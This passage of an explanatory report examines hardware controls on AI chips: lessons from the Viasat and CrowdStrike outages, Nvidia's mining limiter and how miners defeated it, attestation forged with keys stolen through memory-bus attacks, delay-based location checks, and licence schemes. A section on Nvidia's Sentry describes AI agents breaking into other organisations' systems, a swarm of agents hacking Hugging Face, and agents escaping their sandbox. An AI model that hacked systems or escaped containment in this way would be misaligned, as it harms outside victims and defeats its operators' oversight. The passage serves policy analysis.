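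A Washington Post article, reposted as *WP* on the NANOG mailing list for network engineers, helps to explain the contradiction. An official told the newspaper that a software update could revive every modem. Modems normally download updates by satellite, but many of the wiped ones could no longer connect, and their owners could not fix that themselves. Support staff would have had to handle each one, so mailing a new modem to a rural household was quicker.

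Viasat had shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems by 30 March, five weeks after the attack. It sold its service through distributors and usually had no direct contact with users, so the distributors had to identify the affected customers. Thousands of customers were still offline in May, and thousands of the original modems never worked again. Viasat later moved the service to new infrastructure.

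### Wind turbines that kept running

The German manufacturer Enercon used KA-SAT to monitor wind turbines. It lost remote monitoring and control of 5,800 of them, with a combined capacity of 11 gigawatts, according to Reuters' *Satellite outage knocks out thousands of Enercon's wind turbines* (2022). Enercon said these turbines were in central Europe, but many later accounts place all of them in Germany.

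The turbines kept producing electricity because they could regulate themselves without instructions. Grid operators could also still reduce a turbine's output. Power Technology quotes Germany's cybersecurity agency, which expected no effect on grid stability because the grid operators had other means of communication. But Enercon's service staff could no longer monitor the turbines remotely, so they had to rely on owners to report faults.

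Reconnecting the turbines took about eight weeks. By 22 March, 677 wind farms were back online and 618 were not, according to Windfair's *ENERCON regains control of more than 50% of captured turbines*. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online* reports that Enercon had reconnected more than 95% of the turbines by 19 April. Enercon had to replace the satellite modems or fit mobile-phone links. Many of the wind farms had no backup connection, and Enercon began to offer one.

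### CrowdStrike's faulty file

CrowdStrike sells a security program called Falcon, which companies install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of it runs as a driver in the Windows kernel. CrowdStrike occasionally releases a new version of the software, and it frequently sends out small files of detection rules so that Falcon can recognise new kinds of attack.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a type of rule with 21 fields, but the software on customers' computers mistakenly supplied only 20 values. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed for months because every rule of this type, in testing and in use, had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the program never tried to read the missing one.

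On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value in field 21. CrowdStrike's checking tool approved the rule because it was also written for 21 values. On customers' computers the list had only 20, so the program read memory past the end of the list. Windows can close an ordinary program that does this and keep running, but it cannot contain a similar error in the kernel, so the whole computer crashed.

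Microsoft had tested and signed the driver, as SecurityWeek points out, but the file that triggered the crash did not exist yet, so the signature was no evidence of how the driver would handle it.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the file reached about 8.5 million computers in those 78 minutes. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. Computers that were switched off or disconnected at the time were not affected.

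### Millions of repairs by hand

Withdrawing the file did not fix computers that already had it. The driver read the file at each start and the computer crashed again, usually before it could download a correction. GeekWire reported that someone had to start each machine in safe mode, in which Windows loads only essential software, and delete the file. If BitLocker had encrypted the disk, the technician might also need its recovery key. Assuming 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about two million hours of work.

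Microsoft (2024) reports that it put more than 5,000 support engineers on the problem and released a recovery tool. It also worked with Amazon and Google on faster ways to repair machines in their clouds. Customers had many systems running again within hours. CrowdStrike reported that the number of its Windows installations online was more than 97% of the previous week's level by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July, which is within normal weekly variation. These percentages cover all installations, so if many of them never crashed, customers had repaired less than 97% of the crashed machines by 24 July.

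Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had lost $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its own loss at about $500 million. The first figure is a modeled estimate and the second comes from a company that was seeking compensation, and neither is audited.

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the program check the length of the list before reading from it. The company had long released new versions of its software in stages and let customers stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to the rule files, so even customers running an older version received the faulty file that morning. CrowdStrike now sends rules to a small group of machines first and to larger groups only if nothing goes wrong, and customers can choose when and where to install them.

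### Why one recovery was faster

| | Viasat | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Attackers in the management network | A mistake by the supplier |
| How fast it spread | Mostly within 45 minutes | Within 78 minutes |
| Devices disabled | 40,000 to 45,000 modems | About 8.5 million computers |
| Repair | Factory reset or a new modem | Deleting one file |
| Time to restore service | Weeks for many customers, over two months for some | Hours to about ten days |

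CrowdStrike disabled roughly 200 times as many devices as the Viasat attackers did, but its customers recovered much sooner. Most were organisations with technical staff who could reach the computers and had the authority to change them. The repair also needed no spare parts, and nobody was trying to prevent it. Viasat's customers mostly had to wait for new equipment while the attackers kept interfering.

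AI chips are usually in large data centres with technicians nearby. If those technicians are allowed to repair the chips' supervisory layer, a faulty update to it might be closer to the CrowdStrike case. If only the manufacturer can restore a disabled chip, the operator is in much the same position as a Viasat customer, but with far more expensive equipment.

### Slowing the damage down

A staged release would have helped CrowdStrike most. If it had first sent the file to 1% of the computers and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Crashes are easy to notice, so an hour would probably have been long enough to detect the fault.

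A rate limit on management commands could have slowed the attack on Viasat. If the system had let operators rewrite the memory of no more than 500 modems an hour, disabling 40,000 would have taken more than three days, and staff would have had time to intervene. But an intruder with administrator privileges might raise the limit. To prevent that, a separate system would have to enforce it, or a second person outside the management network would have to approve large batches.

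Separating parts of the network also limits the damage. The attack affected only KA-SAT's consumer section, and Viasat's own aviation and government customers were in other sections. But that one section covered both Ukraine and much of the rest of Europe. Separate sections for each country, with different passwords and administrators, might have spared Enercon. Ruben Santamarta, a security researcher who examined one of the wiped modems, told Valentino that an intruder should not be able to compromise a whole network from one entry point. Another specialist warned that extra barriers also make it harder for staff to keep the service running.

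Local control made the biggest difference once the damage had happened. Enercon's turbines could run without the satellite link, and CrowdStrike's customers could start their computers without the faulty driver. If Viasat's modems had kept a protected copy of their original software and had a button to restore it, customers might not have had to wait for replacements.

This kind of control weakens security, because if an owner can start a computer without its security driver, so can an attacker who has taken over the owner's account. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains that suppliers put security software in the kernel partly so that attackers with administrator rights cannot disable it, and accept that failures there are harder to recover from.

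### Safeguards that an unwilling owner could use

Recovering from a faulty update would be harder on AI chips with an off-switch, because the switch may have to work against the owner's wishes. CrowdStrike's customers recovered by using safe mode, but a smuggler could use an equivalent mode on a chip to run it without permission. Designers would have to leave that mode out, and honest owners would lose the quickest way to recover.

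The chip could instead restart only with a one-time code from the manufacturer or the authority, as Intel did for locked laptops. An honest operator could then recover without buying new chips, as long as somebody answered the request and could tell honest operators from smugglers. The part of the chip that checks the code would also have to be separate from the software that had failed, or the same faulty update could disable both.

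Letting operators choose when to install updates is easier to reconcile with an off-switch. Petrie and colleagues suggest a three-month deadline for installing new firmware, which would give an operator time to try it on a few chips and watch for problems before installing it on the rest. A smuggler could also keep running old firmware for those three months. That delay may be tolerable when the aim is to make smuggling less profitable, but it would be far too long in an emergency.

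Limits on shutdown commands involve a similar trade-off. They would hardly affect the response to theft, which requires stopping only the stolen chips, but they would greatly slow a general pause. If the authority could stop at most 1% of all chips a day, an intruder with its powers would face the same limit, but a full pause would take 100 days. An exception for emergencies would restore the authority's speed, but attackers would then try to trigger it. A limit on commands also would not help if the licensing authority itself failed, because a dead man's switch stops chips without any command.

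Regional separation weakens an off-switch the least. Petrie suggests separate keys for different batches of chips, and these could be assigned by region. An authority could still stop every chip by using every key, but it would have more keys to protect. If it gave each region's key to a different government, any of those governments could refuse to join a worldwide pause.

Enercon's engineers had designed its turbines to keep running when they lost contact, so the eight-week outage caused little loss of electricity. A chip with a dead man's switch has to stop if it loses contact for too long. With licences that last for days, it would have stopped in the first week or so unless someone brought it new ones by hand. Delivering licences by hand would be a heavy burden at about 1,300 wind farms, but manageable at a data centre where thousands of chips share a building.

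## Controls already built for Nvidia GPUs

In February 2021 Nvidia began selling a graphics card that slowed down when its owner used it to mine cryptocurrency. A graphics card contains a GPU (graphics processing unit), the type of processor from which Nvidia developed its AI chips. The limit was much milder than an off-switch, since the card still worked, but Nvidia imposed it on mass-market hardware against the wishes of some buyers, who could earn money by defeating it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs now have more advanced security features, which help a distant party check a chip's identity and perhaps its location.

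### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia limited how fast its new GeForce RTX 3060 could mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then rewarded people for computing huge numbers of hashes. GPUs did this well, so miners were buying the cards that gamers wanted. According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, the card's driver detected "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, the number of hashes computed per second, by about half. Nvidia also introduced a separate line of processors for professional miners, so the limit helped it sell different products to the two groups.

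Nvidia told journalists that the mining limit was "not just a driver thing" (Legit Reviews, *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*). The driver, the chip and the card's firmware had to complete a secure handshake. The cards also checked Nvidia's signature on drivers and firmware, so an owner couldn't simply edit the limit out.

In March 2021 Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. The driver contained code meant for internal use, and it went to software developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the cards accepted it because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but many people already had copies, and it had no expiry date. Smith estimated that a card without the limit could earn about $5 a day, which would have covered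 its official price of $329 in 66 days. At half the hash rate this would have taken more than twice as long, because the electricity bill would not have halved.

The damage was limited because the driver worked only on Windows, while large mining operations mostly used Linux. Some of the driver's other mining checks also still worked. Nvidia restored the limit in a later driver, according to Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*, but it could not make people who had kept the faulty driver replace it. Windows Central's *NVIDIA halves hash rate of RTX 3080, 3070, 3060 Ti* reported that Nvidia also put the limit on newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate".

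Miners also found ways around the limit without Nvidia's help. In August 2021 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered 70% of a card's normal mining speed. By May 2022 the software could restore full speed on most models, which outside testers confirmed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. Other miners used the card's full capacity by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time. The limit also slowed Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with an almost identical algorithm, but many other currencies ran at full speed.

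Limiting only certain kinds of AI work on a chip would raise a similar problem, since users could disguise the forbidden work as something else. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power draw and network traffic. But those results came from cloud settings where users weren't trying to evade detection, and nobody has systematically tested the software against users who are. An off-switch that stops all work avoids this problem because it doesn't have to distinguish between kinds of work.

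### A theft and a ransom demand

On 23 February 2022, intruders stole employee credentials and proprietary information from Nvidia, as the company confirmed to SecurityWeek. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. Sophos quotes a message in which the group threatened to publish a folder about Nvidia's hardware unless the company removed the mining limit from all its 30-series cards. The folder apparently included circuit diagrams and driver and firmware code.

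Nvidia kept the limit, and the group published about 20 gigabytes of files, including two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign drivers and other programs. The certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, according to HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware*. Criminals soon used them to make malware look like Nvidia's software. A security consultant quoted in ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) expected Microsoft to block the certificates, and administrators could meanwhile block them on their own computers.

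The certificates were useful for deceiving Windows, but Nvidia signs its GPU firmware with different keys. Stealing those keys could have let anyone write firmware without the limit. In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's hacking campaign, according to The Star's *Jury says UK teens were part of the hacking group* (2023).

The limit lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't need mining. A month later Nvidia released a driver without the limit. Nvidia did not mention this in the release notes, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022). PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change by testing an RTX 3080 Ti, which went from 75 million to 103 million hashes a second. By then mining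 cost more in electricity than it earned.

### What a signature cannot guarantee

The accidental driver passed the signature checks because Nvidia had signed it. A valid signature shows who approved a file, but not whether they meant to release it or knew what it contained. Engineers developing a chip with an off-switch would probably also need firmware versions that ignore the switch, to test chips without constantly renewing licences. If one of these versions left the company with a signature that ordinary chips accept, it could disable the switch on all of those chips.

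A manufacturer could reduce this risk by signing test firmware with a separate key that only test chips accept, and by requiring a second team to approve every release. Rollback protection would help only on chips that had already installed firmware newer than the leaked version, and a smuggler would avoid installing newer firmware. The three-month update deadline that Petrie and colleagues propose could also fail if the firmware enforces it, because firmware without the off-switch might not contain the deadline either. A separate part of the chip that the leaked firmware can't change would have to enforce the deadline.

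### Confidential computing

Nvidia's security features for data centres have a different purpose, which is to let a company process sensitive data, such as medical records or a secret AI model, on a rented GPU without the machine's operator being able to read it. This is called confidential computing. Nvidia first offered it on the H100 and other chips of its Hopper generation, and continues to offer it on the next generation, Blackwell.

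To provide this protection, the GPU needs a server processor with a matching feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. The processor runs the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts so that the rest of the server can't read it. Gu and colleagues describe how this works on an H100.

1. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. They derive separate keys from it for different kinds of traffic, including 32 keys for the engines that copy data.
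2. The GPU closes a region of its memory, and most of its control settings, to the rest of the server.
3. A verifier checks the GPU's certificates and attestation report.
4. If the checks succeed, the user can let the GPU begin work. Data then travels between the virtual machine and the GPU in encrypted form.

The customer also needs proof that the virtual machine is genuine, because a genuine GPU could be attached to a machine that copies everything the customer sends it. The server processor provides this proof by signing a report on the software it loaded, much as a TPM signs a quote. On Intel's processors, a protected program signs the report with a key backed by Intel's certificates (*EnclaveX*, 2026). The verifier needs this report as well as the GPU's.

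Gu and colleagues tested some of these protections on an H100. They tried to read about four million locations through which the server normally reaches the GPU's settings. The share that returned data fell from 7.94% with confidential computing off to 0.02%, or 1,042 locations, with it on. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 locations do, and the researchers called on it to explain them. They also found that the GPU and the virtual machine left some information about their commands unencrypted. An attacker who controlled the server could use that information to follow what the GPU was doing, and might be able to repeat or reorder some commands. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia.

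None of this stops an owner from using the GPU. The mode is a setting that takes effect at the next reset, and a GPU with the mode off does ordinary work without anyone checking an attestation report. To turn attestation into an off-switch, Nvidia would have to design the chip so that it could not run with the mode off.

### Using several GPUs at once

Large AI models don't fit on one GPU, so the protection also has to cover the connections between GPUs. H100s in the same server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVLink traffic between H100s is unencrypted, so secure traffic has to go through the server's main processor. The H100 server that Gu and colleagues used did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs.

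In Nvidia's later arrangement for Hopper, one customer gets every GPU in the machine, so no other customer shares the link. This wastes capacity if the customer needs only two GPUs. Blackwell encrypts NVLink and can divide the GPUs between customers. Yin and Wang (2026) tested this in *The Serialized Bridge* on a server with eight B300s, a high-end Blackwell chip. A customer could have one, two, four or eight GPUs. Two GPUs in the same confidential group exchanged data at 510 gigabytes a second, and separate groups ran side by side without access to each other.

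However, the server's operator runs the software that decides which GPUs can communicate. Yin and Wang found that customers can check their virtual machine and their GPUs, but not this software or the routes it has set up. They did not test connections between servers. Training a leading model takes thousands of GPUs in many servers, so to confirm what a whole training run was doing, a verifier would also need to check those connections.

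Confidential computing barely slows a GPU's calculations. In Yin and Wang's test of matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI, the B300 ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. Moving data in and out slowed much more, with transfers to the GPU falling from about 55 to 11 gigabytes a second. Servers running language models lost 13% to 27% of their output, though changing one software setting recovered more than half of the loss in one test. Most of these results come from single runs, and Yin and Wang work for Phala, a company that sells confidential computing, but the results are good enough to show large effects. An owner who gains nothing from the protection would have a reason to leave it off.

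The sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that it does, while Yin and Wang describe the memory as unencrypted but blocked from outside access. Their measurements fit that description, since encrypting everything the GPU reads and writes would probably have slowed it more. Encryption would matter mainly against an attacker with laboratory equipment, who might try to read the memory directly.

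### Three attacks on the server's memory

In late 2025 researchers published three attacks on the protections in Intel's and AMD's server processors. All three require someone to open the server and attach a small device to its memory.

| Attack | Type of memory | Protections affected | Claimed cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
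| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 |

SGX is an older Intel feature that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. The costs of the first two attacks come from eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, and the cost of TEE.fail comes from The Hacker News (2025). These costs include equipment but not the time of the specialists who developed the attacks.

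TEE.fail matters most for AI chips because it works on DDR5 memory, which current servers use. The attack uses a device that only reads encrypted traffic, but the processor's encryption leaves patterns that an attacker can learn from. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) says the attacker also needs control of the server's operating system. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University used the attack to extract the keys processors use to sign their reports, in some cases from fully updated machines.

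Someone with such a key can sign a report that describes a protected virtual machine when there isn't one. The researchers showed that they could pass Nvidia's attestation this way while running AI work without the protections. They did not have to extract the GPU's own identity key. The GPU's report could be genuine while the report on the surrounding machine was false, and confidential computing needs both to be true. Gu and colleagues had pointed out before TEE.fail that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

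The manufacturers do not plan to fix this. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for offering no remedy in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and gave it a month earlier in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to the Battering RAM researchers. Schneier objected that these features are supposed to stop attackers who have physical access.

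### Cloud tenants and hostile owners

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for most people who rent a server. Their most likely attackers are other customers, hackers who have broken into the provider's software, and administrators working remotely, none of whom can easily attach a device to the memory. An intruder in the building would also have to find the server running the victim's job. The cloud company guards the building and would lose customers if its employees were caught tampering with servers this way. The promised protection is still considerable, since Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes it as covering even attackers with full control of a system's software. Schneier's objection applies more to a customer who doesn't trust the cloud company itself.

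A smuggler has the server in his own building and can ruin a few machines for practice. If each GPU is worth $30,000, a $1,000 device adds about 0.4% to the $240,000 price of eight, which won't deter him. He also controls the operating system from the start, which meets the attack's other requirement.

A smuggler who stole one processor's key might be able to use it to sign false reports for many machines. A verifier who kept records could notice that one key had signed reports for hundreds of GPUs and reject it. But the smuggler could extract more keys, and the verifier would have no direct way to tell a stolen key from one in legitimate use.

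These attacks don't show that an off-switch inside the GPU would fail. If the GPU checked its own licences, as in Petrie's proposal, keys stolen from the server's main processor would not let anyone forge a licence. The smuggler would have to attack the GPU directly, which is harder because its memory is in the same package as the processor and opening the package may destroy the chip. But Nvidia excludes this kind of attack from its threat model as well, so there is little reason to assume that the H100's existing protections would withstand an attack by a well-funded laboratory.

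### Measuring distance by signal delay

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation doesn't establish where a GPU is in Nvidia's system, whose signed report covers identity, firmware and settings. A satellite-navigation receiver would not help much, because an owner can imitate or block satellite signals. Faking an early reply to a timed message is harder, because no signal travels faster than light.

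To check a chip's distance, a server in a known place sends it a nonce and starts a clock. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back. The server checks the signature and calculates

maximum distance = signal speed × (round trip − processing time) / 2

where the processing time is how long the chip needs to sign. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 km a second. If the reply takes 12 milliseconds and signing takes 2, the signal spent 10 milliseconds travelling, or 5 each way. The chip is therefore at most 1,000 km from the server.

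An owner can delay the chip's reply but can't make it arrive before a signal could travel there and back, so added delay can only make the chip look farther away. Suppose a company claims its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a server in Singapore. If the signal's round trip takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km of the server, which is consistent with the claim. If the company had moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds in fibre.

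A slow reply can't prove where a chip is. A chip that takes 30 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, or in Kuala Lumpur behind a slow connection. Cables don't follow straight lines and network equipment adds delay, so even a chip at its declared location always looks somewhat farther away than it is. A slow reply is a reason to measure again or send an inspector. Disabling the chip automatically would be unwise, because a damaged cable could then shut down a lawful data centre.

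The method also works badly near borders. A server in Hanoi could confirm that a chip is within 200 km if the travel time is no more than 2 milliseconds, but a circle of that radius around Hanoi reaches into China. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location, since the chip has to be inside all of their circles, but each server still needs a fast connection to the chip.

The formula gives a reliable limit only if the server doesn't subtract too much processing time or assume too low a signal speed. If it assumes that signing takes 2 milliseconds and a chip can do it in 1, the chip could be 100 km farther away than the calculated limit. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so an owner with a chain of radio towers could keep the chip up to 1,500 km away when the formula for fibre gives 1,000. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed and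 accept a larger circle.

This check depends on the signing key staying in the chip. An owner who extracted the key could copy it to an ordinary computer next to the server. That computer could reply quickly even if the chip were in another country. Without the key, it would have to forward each nonce to the distant chip and wait for the signature, and the measurement would include that delay. The server also has to repeat the check, because the chip could be moved after passing it.

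### Nvidia's fleet software

Nvidia developed a location feature for its chips and demonstrated it privately before releasing it, according to TRT World. It used the confidential-computing functions of Nvidia's newer GPUs and estimated a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia-run servers. The company planned to introduce it on Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older ones. Customers would choose whether to install it. Nvidia described it as a tool for monitoring the health and inventory of a company's GPUs.

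Nvidia has since released fleet-monitoring software, which Jacobs describes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. Customers install it on their own servers, and it sends data to an Nvidia cloud service, where a dashboard shows them each GPU's physical location, power use, temperature and workload. It can also reveal servers whose software versions differ from the rest. Jacobs doesn't explain how the software determines location, so it is unclear whether the released version measures delays as TRT World described.

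Nvidia says the software can't disable a GPU or change what it does, and that it is open source, so customers can inspect what it collects. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a hidden off-switch in the software, but inspecting the software reveals nothing about the GPU's closed firmware.

Jacobs thinks the software is unlikely to do much against smuggling because it remains optional. Smugglers can decline to install it, and if they had to install it, they might alter the open-source program to report a false location. A verifier could trust the location only if the GPU signed the measurement and the verifier checked both the signature and the timing. The software might still help an honest company notice that some of its GPUs were missing. Congress may soon make location checks mandatory for exported chips.

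A regulator could also use other data in the GPU. The H100 has counters for calculations, memory use, power and traffic between chips, and Ansari notes that designers could add limits set by a licence. But the counters were built to find faults, and firmware can access them. Ansari therefore considers adapted counters the weakest of three ways to meter a chip against a hostile owner, and recommends them for domestic rules where companies cooperate.

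### Sentry and the customer's own watchdog

In September 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a system for stopping AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks with little supervision. AI companies had recently disclosed several cases in which their agents had broken into other organizations' computers. The platform has two parts, according to Gulf News. One of them, OpenShell, is open-source software that runs each agent in an isolated environment. It controls which files, networks and passwords the agent can use, and blocks anything the customer hasn't allowed. These restrictions are outside the agent, so it can't remove them by arguing with the model or changing its own instructions.

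Sentry, the second part, runs on a BlueField-4, a separate Nvidia processor that handles a server's networking and security. It monitors the agent and can quarantine it if the agent tries to exceed its permitted limits. Nvidia says the quarantine takes milliseconds. Even if an agent breaks out of OpenShell and takes over the server's main operating system, it doesn't control the hardware Sentry runs on.

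Nvidia vice president Justin Boitano told reporters that the platform could have stopped a swarm of OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, if AI laboratories had been using it to test models. He based this on what Nvidia knew of the incident (Associated Press, 2026). More than 100 companies were using the system at its launch, and Anthropic had helped Nvidia with additional security controls. This shows commercial interest but leaves open how well Sentry works. The claims about its speed and the Hugging Face attack are Nvidia's own, and neither news report describes an independent test. A useful test would give capable agents a reason to escape and measure how often Sentry missed them and how often it stopped legitimate work.

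Sentry's performance will also depend on the rules that customers write. An agent might do harm through a website it is allowed to visit without breaking any of them. Very strict rules will stop more agents in the middle of useful tasks, and someone will be tempted to loosen the rules. Gulf News therefore describes the product as a safety net instead of a universal off-switch for AI.

Sentry can act against an agent because the customer, not the agent, owns the machine. The customer normally decides whether to install Sentry and what it may stop, which makes Sentry closer to a server's management processor than to a dead man's switch that a government could control. Sentry also shares some of the management processor's risks. An intruder who took over the BlueField-4 might be able to disable Sentry or use it to quarantine the customer's agents, and that intruder could be an agent skilled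 at hacking.

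## Firmware licences that expire

An H100 already runs only firmware signed by Nvidia. Offline licensing would make the chip also check for a signed licence to do a limited amount of work, and stop once it had used up that licence. When the US Commerce Department revised its export controls on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for technical ideas that could support them. Two research organisations published detailed proposals in January 2024.

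### The CNAS and RAND reports

*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current "operating licence". The manufacturer or a regulator would renew this licence periodically, much as companies renew licences for proprietary software. Because of the firmware check, owners would have to install security fixes to keep their chips working.

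A regulator could attach conditions to renewal. Fist, interviewed in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* (Knight, 2024), suggested that a developer might be able to deploy a model only if it had scored above some threshold on a safety test. Enforcing this would take more than a licence check, because the chip would also have to prove which model it was running.

The three authors did not think existing chips were ready for hostile owners, so they proposed starting with weaker protection. Makers could first send a firmware version of the licence to chips already approved for export to places with a high risk of smuggling. They could then add packaging that shows signs of tampering, which would help wherever inspectors could visit. Later chips would resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need between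 18 months and four years to develop adequate hardware security. Packaging that shows signs of tampering would deter an owner who fears getting caught, but not a government that openly breaks the rules.

RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, published its report, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, the same month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes three components of the licensing scheme. A licence sets an allowance, a meter measures how much of it the chip has used, and a "throttling action" restricts the chip when nothing is left. The meter could count clock cycles, energy, calculations, or data moving to memory or between chips. An allowance of clock cycles runs down whatever the chip is doing, whereas a limit on traffic between chips would mainly affect large clusters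 and leave most single-chip work alone.

According to Ansari, in RAND's version a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. A smuggler would need 100 of these GPUs to match one licensed GPU, which at $30,000 each would cost $3 million, plus electricity. An honest operator who missed a renewal could still switch the machines on and test them, but could do almost no useful work.

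### Intel On Demand

RAND compared its scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial service for server processors. Intel sold certain fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors with some features switched off, and customers could pay to turn them on permanently or pay for metered use. The features included circuits that speed up data transfer and analysis, and SGX, Intel's protection for individual programs, according to TechSpot. The processor could also issue signed reports of its licence state and meter reading, according to Intel's documentation.

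The comparison with Intel On Demand is weaker for an off-switch because it controlled optional extras, and the processor did ordinary work without them. A customer who bought a permanent activation never had to renew it. Someone who cheated would have gained a few accelerators, so Intel had much less to protect than a government trying to keep a whole AI chip from working.

Intel has since quietly discontinued the service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. TechSpot reports that the service's public code was archived on 10 November 2025. Ansari still described On Demand as commercially viable in April 2026, which now looks doubtful. Supporters of offline licensing can no longer cite it as a current product, though its end is little evidence about whether such licences work technically.

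### A licence of a quadrillion cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out the simplest version he could, aiming to get it onto chips within a year. A more secure hardware version could follow in two to four years and use the same licences, so regulators would not have to change their approval process.

Each licence is a small signed file that contains a number of clock cycles, the device number of one chip and a licence number. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie chose this measure because every AI chip can count cycles and because the count roughly tracks how long the chip has been running.

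1. The chip completes secure boot and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the device number matches its own, that the licence number is higher than any it has already used, and that the allowance is reasonable (a negative number is not). It also checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
3. If no licence passes, the chip displays an error message that asks for one and refuses to compute.
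4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number, adds the allowance to the meter and works normally.
5. The meter falls as the clock runs. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step.

The chip could hold several licences at once, so that an honest user would not be interrupted each time one ran out.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. If the chip runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second, the licence lasts

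10<sup>15</sup> / (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

An owner who turns the chip off after two days loses the remaining 4.8 days of the licence. To save them, the chip would need memory that it could rewrite repeatedly but its owner could not change, and this is harder to build than a record that only grows.

The 6.8 days are running time, because a chip that is switched off uses no cycles. An owner could keep an unused licence for a year and still get 6.8 days from it. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents with signed compute licences, includes an expiry date as well as a budget. An expiry date would stop owners from saving licences indefinitely, but the chip would need a clock that its owner could not stop or set back.

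### What the design needs

Petrie's firmware depends on secure boot, rollback protection, and protected memory for the device number and the record of used licences. He infers from Nvidia's product description that the H100 has all three, because rollback protection needs protected memory. The description does not show how much of that memory is free.

He estimates that engineers could develop a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. He acknowledges that these figures are rough, because chip makers do not publish the details that determine how much work is needed. He expects the job to be easier than Nvidia's mining limiter, which had to recognise one type of workload. The estimate covers only development, and somebody would also have to set up a licensing office and persuade owners to install the firmware.

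Nvidia could load the firmware onto new chips at the factory. For chips already sold, Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment in later export decisions. These measures would have little effect on someone who has already smuggled chips into a forbidden country, so the update would mostly reach law-abiding owners. The licence would do more to curb smuggling of chips sold afterwards.

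Petrie suggests that chip makers might cooperate if licensing let them sell to customers whom export rules now exclude. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department promise access to export markets in return for specific security features. The risk is that the government cannot take the chips back if a buyer later defeats the licence check. CNAS would therefore base export permissions on the device's security features and the danger in each country, and would have researchers attack the features first. A licence check in firmware alone would be a poor reason to allow sales to a hostile state.

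### Eight ways around the licence

Petrie lists eight classes of weakness.

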